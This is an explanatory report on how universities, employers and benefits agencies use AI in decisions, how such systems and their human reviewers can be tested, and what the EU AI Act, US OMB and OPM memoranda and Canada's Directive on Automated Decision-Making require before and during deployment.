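# Testing and human oversight of AI in admissions, hiring and public administration before it goes into use

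## How AI enters admissions, hiring and administrative decisions

Universities, employers and public agencies have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a place, a job or a benefit. The software might read a school transcript, rank several hundred CVs, or look for inconsistencies in a benefits claim. A person usually reviews the output, or should, and officials tend to point to that person when asked what happens if the software gets a case wrong. An organisation can test both the software and the reviewer before it relies on either.

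An *automated process* is a step in an administrative decision that software carries out, whether the software follows fixed rules or runs a language model, and whether or not a person later reviews the result. *Deployment* is the point from which a system's output can affect a real person's case. For example, Syracuse University in New York first tried its admissions software on old applications with personal information removed, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Syracuse University adds AI review to undergraduate admissions*. That trial came before deployment, which begins when the software processes the first current applicant's transcript, so it could not hurt anyone's chances.

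High application volumes drive much of the interest in AI. Edith Cowan University in Australia handles about 70,000 applications a year, and its managers told a technology conference that it loses students when it responds slowly, according to iTnews' *Edith Cowan University is building AI into its admissions process*. In American food assistance, the pressure is financial. *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Blake, 2026) reports that most states with payment error rates of 6 percent or more in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) will eventually have to cover 5, 10 or 15 percent of benefit costs themselves. The national error rate was 10.62 percent in fiscal year 2025, so many states have a reason to buy software that finds errors.

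### One file, from intake to appeal

When someone applies to a selective university, the admissions office receives the form, essays, transcript and letters of recommendation and opens a record. This stage is called *intake*. The office then does a *completeness check* to see whether anything is missing. The University of Pennsylvania uses AI for this check and for other tasks it describes as "administrative rather than evaluative", and Higher Ed Dive reported that staff review the results before they affect a student's file. This review matters even for administrative tasks, because if software wrongly marks a transcript as missing and nobody reads incomplete files, the application fails without anyone judging it.

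In the next step, *extraction or summary*, a person or a tool turns the documents into material that a reader can use quickly. *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it* (Gecker, 2025) reports that Georgia Tech introduced a tool that reads transfer students' transcripts so that staff need not enter each course by hand, and that Stony Brook University has tested tools that condense essays and recommendation letters. Stony Brook wants the summaries to highlight circumstances such as an illness or a death in the family, which change how an admissions officer reads a bad year of grades.

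The file may get a *score or ranking*. Virginia Tech's AI essay reader, for example, supplies one of the two scores on each short essay. In *human review*, a person looks at the file, often with the summary or score in view. The office then makes its *decision*, sends a *notice*, and hears any *appeal*.

Employers and benefits agencies follow similar steps, and the last two depend on the earlier ones. Kevin De Liban successfully sued Arkansas over an algorithm that set people's hours of home care under Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. He found that for more than a year and a half nobody on the state's staff could explain how the algorithm worked, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). An agency in that position can send a notice but can't give a proper reason for its decision, so the recipient has little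 to contest on appeal.

Appeals also come late. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment fraud system, MiDAS, sent automated messages accusing tens of thousands of residents of wrongfully taking benefits. Blake put the number of false accusations in the first two years at about 40,000. The state later reviewed 22,000 of the fraud determinations and found no fraud in 93 percent. By then the agency had demanded repayment with penalties and interest, and more than 1,000 people had declared bankruptcy, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026).

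### Where the software sits

Syracuse's admissions office uses generative AI to do the first review of transcripts and draft a short summary of each application, while staff read every application and make every decision. In recruitment, Denmark's largest job portal, Jobindex, shows its recruiters a list of recommended candidates before they search a database of over 180,000 CVs. Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied this set-up in detail in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*. Michigan's benefits agency uses a tool named MiCARA to look for possible errors in SNAP cases before staff approve them.

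Nobody has a good count of such uses. Gecker quoted a representative of the American association of admissions counsellors who said the trend was too new to gauge. Officials from the University of Michigan, Rice University and the University of Georgia have said their institutions do not use AI to review applications.

Published results are also less informative than they look. Michigan's chief operating officer for health and human services told a state Senate subcommittee that MiCARA had reviewed 17,500 cases in three months and caught more than $150,000 in potential payment errors. Michigan Public attributed the dollar figure to about 1,500 of the reviews, while Blake attributed it to all 17,500. Either way, the errors are only potential, and the state has not disclosed how often the tool flags a correct case. The figures therefore measure the volume of the tool's work but give very little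 indication of its accuracy.

### Kinds of software and how each fails

Fixed-rule software applies conditions that people wrote, such as referring a claim if declared income exceeds the limit. The same input always gives the same output, and a patient person can trace why. The software fails when a rule misstates the policy or when real circumstances don't fit its categories, and it makes the same error on every file of that kind. Axios gave the example of someone who loses a benefit they qualify for because they reported slightly different incomes on two aid applications. A rule that treats any mismatch as grounds for refusal will also reject eligible applicants whose figures differ only because they rounded one of them.

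A model trained on past cases instead picks up statistical patterns that link old files to their recorded outcomes. Its characteristic weakness is that the recorded outcome is often a stand-in for what the organisation cares about. The Jobindex recommender, for example, compares the text of a job advert with that of a CV and produces a matching score. Its developers trained it on the feedback candidates gave after a recruiter contacted them, because the company does not learn whether the candidate got the job. In the period that Kaya and Bogers studied, 14.86 percent of contacted candidates responded positively, 13.67 percent responded negatively, and the rest never answered. A high score therefore means roughly that the candidate would welcome the approach, which is useful to a recruiter but does not show that the candidate would do the job well. The model can also learn an official's prejudices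 when the recorded outcome is that official's earlier decision.

A language model prompted with a rubric doesn't need data on the institution's past decisions. Staff write instructions, often adapted from the scoring guide that human readers use, and the model uses them to produce a score, a summary or an explanation from the file. It can hallucinate, stating things that are not in the file, and it can give a different score when somebody rewords the prompt or runs it again. A reader who opens the original file can catch an invented fact. Omissions are harder to catch, because a summary that leaves out a parent's death gives no sign that anything is missing. The explanation that comes with a score may also read well without accurately describing what produced the score.

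Tools that score text face a further problem because applicants change how they write. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill used AI to rate the writing quality of application essays and later dropped the automatic scores. A spokesperson told the student newspaper that widespread AI-assisted writing had made the ratings less useful, according to CNN's *As students rely on AI in college applications, admissions offices scramble* (2026). Testing the tool on essays written before chatbots would not have revealed this problem.

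Many products combine several of these methods. MiCARA, for example, pairs AI with rules-based indicators, so a tester needs to know which of the two raised each flag.

### In the loop and on the loop

A *human in the loop* reviews each case before the decision takes effect, while a *human on the loop* supervises the system and steps in only for exceptions.

Edith Cowan University's admissions system gathers the evidence on an applicant, recommends an outcome and sends uncertain or complex applications to an experienced assessor. The university would like the system to make offers automatically, iTnews reported, and its director of student administration says it is "reasonably confident we don't need a human-in-the-loop every time". The rule that separates certain cases from uncertain ones would then be very important, because no assessor would review an application on which the system was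 confident but wrong.

The two labels apply to a single step in the process, but people often misapply them to the whole organisation. An employer may have a recruiter who carefully reads every shortlisted CV, but nobody who reads the CVs that software removed beforehand. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, warned applicants in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) that an employer may reject an application that scores below a set threshold before a recruiter can look at it. The ICO found automation most common in early-stage filtering, according to National Technology News' *ICO warns businesses over use of automated hiring tools*.

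After talking to more than 30 employers, the regulator concluded in the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* (2026) that many of those who automate recruitment are likely making some decisions with no meaningful human involvement. The employers volunteered for these conversations and the ICO did not audit them, so the finding can't give a rate for employers in general. Carter (2026), in *Recruitment Rewired*, a law firm's summary of the findings, noted that many of the organisations had believed they did have a human in the loop. (What the law counts as human review is a separate matter.)

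A filter applied before human review determines which cases the reviewer sees. Rankings can have a similar effect without formally rejecting anyone. Jobindex recruiters can ignore the recommended list and search for themselves, but they view an average of about 106 CVs per job, out of more than 180,000, so whatever puts a candidate near the top of a list strongly affects who gets looked at. In benefits administration, Nevada's software gives potential errors in SNAP cases a risk score so that workers can take the riskiest first, which leaves the low-scoring cases until last.

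### Counting the errors

Suppose 1,000 people apply and 200 are qualified. The share of applicants who are qualified, here 20 percent, is the *base rate*. A screen passes 160 of the qualified applicants and 80 of the 800 unqualified ones.

| | Qualified | Not qualified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed by the screen | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| Rejected by the screen | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

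The screen makes 80 *false acceptances*, in which it passes an unqualified person, and 40 *false rejections*, in which it turns away a qualified one. It is right about the other 880 of the 1,000 people, so a vendor could truthfully advertise 88 percent accuracy. A screen that rejected everybody would be 80 percent accurate. This screen rejects a fifth of the qualified applicants, and a third of the people it passes are unqualified.

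The base rate has a large effect on what a pass is worth. Call the base rate *b*, the share of unqualified people who pass *f*, and the share of qualified people who fail *m*. The share of passed applicants who are unqualified is then

*f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *m*)*b*].

In the example, *f* is 0.1 and *m* is 0.2, which gives one third. If the same screen is used on a pool of 1,000 people with only 50 qualified, it passes 40 of them along with 95 unqualified people, so 70 percent of those passed are now unqualified. A vendor's results from one pool of applicants therefore don't carry over to a pool with a different share of qualified people.

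If a reviewer then checks the 240 files that passed the screen and makes no errors, she removes all 80 false acceptances, and the office ends up with 160 qualified people and no visible mistakes. But she cannot find the 40 qualified applicants the screen rejected, because she never sees their files. Someone would have to open rejected files to find them. Since 40 of the 760 rejected applicants are qualified, a random sample of 100 files would turn up about five.

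In fraud and error checks, flagging a correct claim is the equivalent of a false rejection. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that selects claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for staff to review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* cites research by the Administrative Fairness Lab showing that only 21 percent of such reviews find a payment error, so roughly four in five claimants reviewed go through the process unnecessarily. That figure covers only the claims staff reviewed, so it is not the error rate among all claims. Judging the model would also require knowing how many errors there are in the claims it did not select. In October 2026 the department told Parliament that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). This is consistent with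 testing the model, since a payment review comes at an earlier stage than a fraud investigation.

Official measures can miss the same errors that a reviewer misses. A finance expert pointed out to Blake that the main SNAP payment error rate covers overpayments and underpayments but leaves out people a state wrongly denied. A state could improve its rate and save money while wrongly denying more people.

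### What needs testing

An organisation has to test the system, the reviewers, and the two working together. To test the system, it runs it on files whose right answers are known and fills in a table like the one above. It also needs to find out whether reviewers notice wrong outputs, because people tend to accept what a system proposes without enough checking (*automation bias*).

Calculating the combined result from those two tests requires assuming that reviewers would make the same mistakes whatever the software had shown them. On that assumption, if reviewers wrongly turn down one in ten of the 160 qualified people who reach them, they reject 16 more, and the process as a whole misses 56 of the 200.

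Kaya and Bogers found that recruiters at Jobindex who searched by themselves produced lists of candidates that were fairer between men and women than the recommender's lists. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations first and then searched for more candidates. Kaya works at Jobindex. The recruiters also chose when to consult the recommendations, so part of the difference may come from the kinds of job involved. Even so, separate tests of the recruiters and the recommender would not have predicted this result, because averaging the two would have put the combination somewhere in between.

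## What laws and official rules require before a system is used

An institution's legal duty to run such tests depends on where it is, whether it is a public body and what it uses the software for. Three sets of rules are the most detailed. The European Union's AI Act covers public and private institutions. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, covers US federal agencies. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal departments.

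| Institution | Main rule | Who has to test | What has to be on file | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU university, employer or benefits agency | AI Act, for high-risk systems | The system's provider, usually a vendor | Technical documentation with test reports (provider); fundamental rights impact assessment (public bodies and some private ones) | 2 December 2027, with exceptions for older systems |
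| US federal agency | M-25-21, for high-impact AI | The agency | Testing and risk mitigation plans; AI impact assessment | 3 April 2026 |
| US state agency, university or private employer | No federal equivalent of M-25-21; some state and city rules | Varies | Varies | Varies |
| Canadian federal department | Directive on Automated Decision-Making | The department | Published Algorithmic Impact Assessment; peer review at levels II to IV | 1 April 2020 |

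Discrimination and data protection laws also apply. For example, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions. California, Colorado and New York City have adopted their own rules.

### Which uses the EU treats as high-risk

Most of the AI Act's testing and oversight duties apply only to *high-risk systems*, which include those whose intended purpose is listed in Annex III. In education, the list covers software that decides who is admitted to an institution, grades work or monitors students during exams. In employment, it covers software used to target job adverts, filter applications and evaluate candidates, as well as software used after hiring to decide on promotion or dismissal and to monitor performance. In public administration, it covers software that authorities use to judge whether someone is eligible for essential benefits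 and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

Human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk under draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*. A recruitment tool may be high-risk if it materially influences the decision, even where a person makes it, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the EU AI Act authoritatively. The Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026).

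Article 6(3) makes an exception for systems on the list that pose no significant risk, for instance because they don't materially influence the outcome. To use it, a provider has to show that the system does one of four things:

- it carries out a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
- it checks finished decisions for departures from earlier patterns;
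- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A tool like Georgia Tech's, which moves course records from a transcript into a database, would probably count as performing a narrow procedural task if an EU university used it. Summaries of essays and recommendation letters, which Stony Brook has tested, are harder to classify. They prepare an assessment, which is a reason to apply the exception. But a reader who relies on the summary and never opens the letter may decide differently because of what the summary left out, and then the tool has influenced the outcome.

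The exception never covers *profiling*, which in EU law means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, economic situation or reliability. Tools that rank candidates or give benefits claimants a risk score do this, even if the vendor considers the task preparatory. According to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, the draft guidelines also exclude complex configurations that materially influence high-risk decisions from the exception. This would presumably apply to a chain of tools that each look harmless.

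A provider that relies on the exception must write down its reasoning before it sells the system or puts it into use, and must enter the system in an EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, shortened the database entry but kept the duty to document. National authorities can ask for the document, but nobody has to approve it first. An institution that buys an "exempt" tool should ask the vendor for this written assessment, because if the vendor is wrong about the exemption, the tool may have had none of the testing that the Act requires.

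### What the provider has to test

The Act divides responsibility between the *provider* and the *deployer*. The provider develops a system, or commissions it, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its work. A university that buys an admissions tool is normally the deployer. Jobindex would be both, because it built its recommender for its own recruiters.

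Under Article 9, the provider must test a high-risk system before it goes on the market or into use, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. A metric might be the share of qualified applicants that a screen rejects, and the threshold would be the highest share the provider will accept. The screen in the earlier worked example rejected 40 of 200 qualified applicants, or 20 percent, so it would fail if the provider had set the limit at 10 percent beforehand and pass if the limit was 25 percent. Article 9 allows either limit, as long as the provider can justify it as appropriate.

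The Act doesn't define "probabilistic". Presumably the word is there because every test uses a sample. If a screening system wrongly rejects 2 of 20 qualified applicants in a test, the sample rate is 10 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 32 percent. A provider that had promised a rate under 15 percent could not claim that this test showed it.

Other articles require the test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the provider must examine them for biases that could lead to discrimination. The provider's instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The technical documentation must include test logs and test reports, dated and signed by the person responsible.

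Testing for bias often requires data that institutions are reluctant to use, such as ethnicity or health. The Digital Omnibus lets both providers and deployers process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Such processing is optional for deployers, and the amendment expressly creates no duty to look for bias.

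After testing an admissions, hiring or benefits tool, the company that built it assesses its own compliance. Among the systems in Annex III of the Act, outside assessment bodies currently have a role only for biometric ones, as the European Union confirmed in the Omnibus. The company reviews its own documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and registers the system. Authorities can investigate afterwards, and companies that breach these duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. But a vendor that merely chose a lenient threshold has broken no obvious rule, so it's hard to say what an authority would fine it for.

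Under Article 25, an institution also becomes a provider, even if it writes no software, when it gives a high-risk purpose to a system that isn't high-risk, such as a general chatbot. An admissions office that writes a rubric and has a chatbot score essays with it would take on the duties to test, document and register. The Omnibus requires the original supplier to help by sharing technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. But the supplier doesn't have to do any of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system, and the admissions office would then have to meet all of a provider's duties with only the information an ordinary customer gets.

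### What the institution itself owes

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties, which don't include running its own tests before use. A university or employer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. (Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it.) If the institution controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must monitor the system in use, keep logs for at least six months and, if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, suspend it and alert the provider. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. An institution that uses one to help make decisions about people must tell those people.

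The missing duty matters because a vendor's results may not hold for a different pool of applicants, as the worked example showed. A university could meet every duty listed in Article 26 without finding out how the tool performs on its own applicants. One could read the duties on monitoring and input data as requiring some local testing, but neither specifies when to test or how much.

The rules on staff training are also weaker now. The Act used to require providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of *AI literacy* among their staff. Since the Omnibus, they need only take measures to support it, and they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) advises businesses that they now face less risk if individual employees fall short.

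Article 27 of the EU AI Act also requires some organisations to complete a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they first use a high-risk system. The requirement covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and users of certain credit-scoring and insurance tools. A state university or a benefits agency must therefore complete one. A private university probably must too, since the Act's recitals name education among the public services that private organisations may provide. A private company that screens job applicants for itself does not need an assessment, but a public hospital using the same software does.

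The assessment describes how the institution will use the system and how often, who will be affected, how it might harm them, how people will oversee it, and what the institution will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints. The institution must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results. The Omnibus lets the institution reuse relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment and requires the EU's AI Office to draw up a template questionnaire. Since the assessment requires a description of risks but no measurements, an institution could complete it without running the system.

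### The December 2027 date and the unfinished standards

The EU originally planned to apply these duties from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, because technical standards were late and many national authorities weren't ready.

The Act will apply to systems already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly after that date. If at least one unit of a product was on the market in time, the exemption also covers units sold later. For example, a vendor that lawfully sells a hiring tool to a single employer in November 2027 can keep selling the same model to others without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, but no such deadline applies to private employers.

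Morgan Lewis' *Changes to EU AI Act Deadlines* (2026), written shortly before the EU adopted the Omnibus, advised employers to use the delay as extra time to prepare. This is sensible advice for employers, but vendors now have a reason to put their products on the market early and then avoid changing the design. Products built on language models may not keep the exemption for long, because vendors replace the underlying model every few months. People will probably disagree about whether a new model counts as a significant change in design.

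Standards are supposed to turn the Act's general requirements into engineering practice. A provider that follows a *harmonised standard* (one the Commission has recognised in the EU's Official Journal) is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. The first for the Act is EN 18286, on quality management, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published in July 2026. It takes effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. EN 18286 gives a provider a framework for governance, documentation and control throughout a product's life. But it isn't specific to any sector, so it is of little help to a provider deciding how many qualified applicants a hiring screen may reject.

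The standards closer to testing are still in draft. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), which matches the subject of Article 9, went out to national members for comment in May 2026. The draft on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, reached the same stage that month and is listed for publication on 30 May 2027, six months before the duties begin. Portail Qualité's *Fiche technique AI Act standards*, a Luxembourg government summary, counts 35 standards under development. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided to let a draft skip its final vote if the comment round goes well, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They will deal with the comments in the next version, so the first edition of a standard may contain problems that people have already pointed out.

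### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

The US memorandum, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), makes the agency that uses *high-impact AI* responsible for testing it. It defines high-impact AI as AI whose output serves as a *principal basis* for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. An output is a principal basis if it in fact supplies the justification for the decision. For example, a flag on a claim is a principal basis if a caseworker copies it into the file as her reason, but it may not be if she checks the claim against payslips and bases her decision on those.

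OMB lists uses that it presumes are high-impact when they meet this test. They include deciding whether people qualify for federal benefits, detecting benefit fraud, and screening applicants for federal jobs. An agency can conclude that a listed use doesn't meet the test, but an official must notify the agency's Chief AI Officer in writing and the agency must publish a summary. As in the EU, a system can count as high-impact even if a person oversees the decision.

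The memorandum governs only federal agencies' own use of AI, so it does not cover a state-run tool such as Michigan's MiCARA, even though the benefits involved are federal. It also excludes software that follows fixed rules, and it creates no rights for the public.

### The seven minimum practices

Agencies had a year to put seven practices in place for every high-impact use, and must safely stop using any AI that doesn't comply. (Pilot programmes are largely exempt, under conditions.)

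The first practice is testing before deployment. The agency must prepare tests and risk mitigation plans that reflect expected real-world outcomes. Many agencies buy AI as a service and never see the model, its code or its training data. OMB still requires them to test it through *black-box testing*, which uses only inputs and outputs. The agency can send test cases to the service and record the outputs, or give evaluation data to the vendor and obtain the results.

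An agency gets better evidence if it submits the test cases itself, because a vendor that runs the test also sees the questions. Elsewhere in the memorandum, OMB encourages agencies to make sure that vendors don't train their systems on known test data. An agency that has to hand over its files can at least keep the correct answers and mark the results itself. Black-box testing is adequate for counting false acceptances and false rejections but less useful for explaining them, and the results may stop being valid if the vendor changes the model without telling anyone.

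The second practice is a written impact assessment, which the agency must complete before deployment and update over time. The agency must state the AI's purpose and its expected benefit compared with the existing process, supported by metrics or qualitative analysis. This comparison is useful because caseworkers also make mistakes, and the AI's error rate means little without theirs. The assessment also covers data quality, costs, possible effects on privacy and civil rights, and a schedule for reassessment. It needs an independent review and the signature of the person who accepts the risk.

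The third practice is to keep testing after deployment, with monitoring that can detect changes in the system, its data or its setting. For example, North Carolina's essay scores became less useful once applicants began writing with chatbots, and an agency would need to notice that kind of change.

The next two requirements concern people. Agencies must periodically train and assess the operators of an AI system on that specific system, so that they can interpret its output and act on it. Agencies must also ensure human oversight suitable for a high-impact use and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits harm. OMB's requirement to assess operators is close to a requirement to test them, but an agency could meet it with a short quiz after a training course. The memorandum does not require agencies to check whether operators notice wrong outputs.

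Under the last two practices, agencies must give people affected by an AI-enabled decision access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". Agencies can adapt an existing appeals process for this. They must also give users and the public a way to submit feedback, where appropriate, and use that feedback in their decisions about the AI.

Only an agency's Chief AI Officer can waive one or more of these practices for a particular system. The officer must find in writing, based on a risk assessment specific to that system and its context, that complying would leave people less safe or their rights less protected overall, or would unacceptably obstruct the agency's critical work. A team's heavy workload or a vendor's delay would not obviously meet either condition. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify each year that it is still valid,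 and the agency must publish a summary with the justification.

### What agencies had done by April 2026

The deadline for federal agencies to meet AI risk management requirements was 3 April 2026. Reporters contacted 28 agencies for FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and compared their answers with agencies' published inventories of AI uses.

The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements. Its new inventory listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents. Veterans Affairs filled in all nine compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that assist with colonoscopies and breast exams. It moved four others back to a pre-deployment stage or retired them, which meant the requirements no longer applied to them.

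NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its own inventory showed that monitoring was still in development and that nobody had completed the independent review. The State Department retired one high-impact use, and the inventory entries for its other two had no information about an appeal process. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements.

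Other agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this with a records management system, and the Department of Energy with two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. These changes may well be correct, since an office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But reclassifying a system takes much less work than testing it, and an outsider can't judge the change without seeing the reasoning.

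FedScoop found only one waiver in use. It excused a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, and the Department of Energy didn't even class that tool as high-impact. The departments of Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had neither answered nor posted updated inventories.

The deadline clearly had some effect, because agencies stopped or withdrew systems they had been using. It is much harder to tell whether the remaining systems work, because the test results that agencies reported in their inventories included no error rates. Few of the examples involved benefits or hiring, so they show little about how agencies tested such systems.

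### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's federal government bases its requirements on how much is at stake in the decision. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the Directive covers both systems that make administrative decisions and systems that only support an official who makes them. An administrative decision is one that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Directive also covers rules-based software, which OMB leaves out. It doesn't apply to private employers or universities.

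The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before a system goes into production. The assessment is an online questionnaire with weighted questions about the system's design, its algorithm, the type of decision, its impact and the data. A project's score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four levels it falls into. Appendix C of the Directive, as amended in 2023, sets requirements for each level.

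| Level | Score | Peer review before launch | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | The system, without direct human involvement |
| II | 26–50% | At least one reviewer | The system, without direct human involvement |
| III | 51–75% | At least one reviewer | A person, with human intervention during the process |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two reviewers | A person, with human intervention during the process |

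Reviewers may come from government, universities, non-governmental organisations or specialist contractors, and the department must publish the review or a plain-language summary. Alternatively, the department may publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* confirms that the requirement begins at level II.

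Before launching a system at any level, a department must test its data and model for unintended bias and other factors that could unfairly affect outcomes. A level IV system gets more reviewers than a level I system, but the Directive doesn't require it to pass a harder test.

The boundary between levels II and III matters most because a level II system can decide a case with no person involved. Planned safeguards can move a project from level III to level II. The questionnaire includes questions on mitigation, and a department that earns at least 80 percent of the available mitigation points gets 15 percent off its risk score. With that reduction, a project that scores 55 percent on risk would drop to level II, and the department would no longer need a person to make the final decision.

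Carrying out the measures in Appendix C doesn't lower a system's impact level. Only a new assessment with updated information can change it, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. A department must also redo the assessment when the system's functionality or scope changes. The Treasury Board revises the Directive from time to time, as shown in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), so a department should check its requirements against the text in force when it does the assessment.

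The level measures the stakes of the decision and hardly reflects the quality of the software, so an accurate system and a poor one, used for the same decision with the same data, could get identical scores. The department also answers the questions about its own project, although outsiders can challenge the answers once they are published.

### Rules without pass marks

All three sets of rules let the organisation that provides or uses the system decide what counts as passing a test. The AI Act at least requires the provider to choose its threshold before it sees the results. OMB specifies in some detail what an agency must document, but requires only that the AI perform "at an appropriate level". Canada's Directive specifies exactly who must review a system and who must make the decision, but lets the department judge whether the results of the bias tests are acceptable.

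Lawmakers have good reasons not to set a required accuracy figure. If a law required 85 percent accuracy from any screening tool, the screen in the worked example would pass, even though it rejects a fifth of the qualified applicants. Where very few applicants are qualified, a program that rejected everybody would pass too. The acceptable error rate also depends on how much harm an error does. If software wrongly marks a transcript as missing, a clerk may be able to fix it in a minute, but a person who wrongly loses home care may come to serious harm before anyone hears the appeal. A legal figure can also lead organisations to focus on what it measures, as the SNAP payment error rate does by leaving out wrongful denials.

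The case against letting organisations choose their own pass mark is that they usually want the system to pass. A vendor needs the sale, and an agency may already have paid for the software. Words like "appropriate" are hard to enforce, because a regulator has to prove that a threshold was unreasonable for a purpose the provider itself described. A university comparing two admissions tools may also find that one vendor reports overall accuracy while the other reports agreement with past decisions, and neither figure shows how many good applicants each tool rejects.

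I̶t is possible to standardise the measurements without fixing the result.

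## When a person's review counts as human oversight

A caseworker can approve an AI recommendation after reading the claimant's whole file or only the recommendation itself. Either way, the record shows her name and the word "approved". Lawmakers and officials have tried to distinguish these cases because many duties depend on whether a person really made the decision.

### The "principal basis" test in federal hiring

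The US government's most detailed guidance on when a person's review counts as human oversight concerns its own hiring. Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, issued *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* on 27 August 2026 (Kupor, 2026). The memorandum encourages federal agencies to use AI at every stage of hiring and explains when AI output is a principal basis for a decision, the test for a high-impact use under M-25-21.

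OPM calls the inquiry "functional, not formal". An agency has to identify what actually justifies a decision, and a signature isn't enough to show that. If an official examines the supporting material, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result, OPM generally treats the official's own judgement as the justification. If officials in practice approve outputs without independently reviewing the underlying record, the output is still the principal basis for the decision, even though the workflow includes a review step.

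Suppose a tool flags an applicant as lacking the required year of specialised experience. One official opens the résumé, finds that the two relevant jobs add up to seven months, and records that as her reason. Another reads only the tool's output and writes "lacks one year of specialised experience". Kupor advised agencies to treat a use of AI as high-impact when the recorded reasons for an adverse recommendation only restate the tool's output, as the second official's do.

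The memorandum applies the test to seven groups of uses. OPM presumes three are high-impact, and says the other four may fall under the presumption but typically aren't high-impact.

| Use of AI | Presumed high-impact | Usually not high-impact if | High-impact if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting job descriptions and announcements | Possibly | The responsible official independently reviews, revises and adopts the draft | The official adopts it without substantive, documented review |
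| Drafting qualification requirements, scoring plans and interview questions | Possibly | Staff validate the draft against the job's actual duties | Staff don't carry out and document that validation before use |
| Checking résumés and documents against minimum qualifications | Yes | An official reviews the whole application and justifies the result from it | Officials ratify outputs without reviewing the record |
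| Recommending whom to exclude or select | Yes | The official records an independent conclusion that cites the application | The official's reasons merely restate the tool's |
| Scoring or ranking candidates | Yes | An official can trace each score to the scoring plan and the applicant's answers | Nobody can review how the tool arrived at the score |
| Checking the file before a final offer | Possibly | The tool only points out gaps for staff to follow up | The output influences a candidate's rank, rating or eligibility |
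| Analysing completed hiring | Possibly | The results describe overall patterns | The agency reuses the results to decide about an individual (this needs a new assessment) |

The condition on scoring is hard to meet. Federal agencies score applicants with a *crediting plan*, which sets out how many points each kind of evidence earns, and the certifying official must be able to confirm that the score follows the plan. A language model's explanation of its own score would not be enough, because it may be inaccurate. The official could confirm the score by applying the plan to the applicant's answers herself, but this takes about as long as scoring the application by hand, so an agency that wants to save time has a strong reason to cut the check short.

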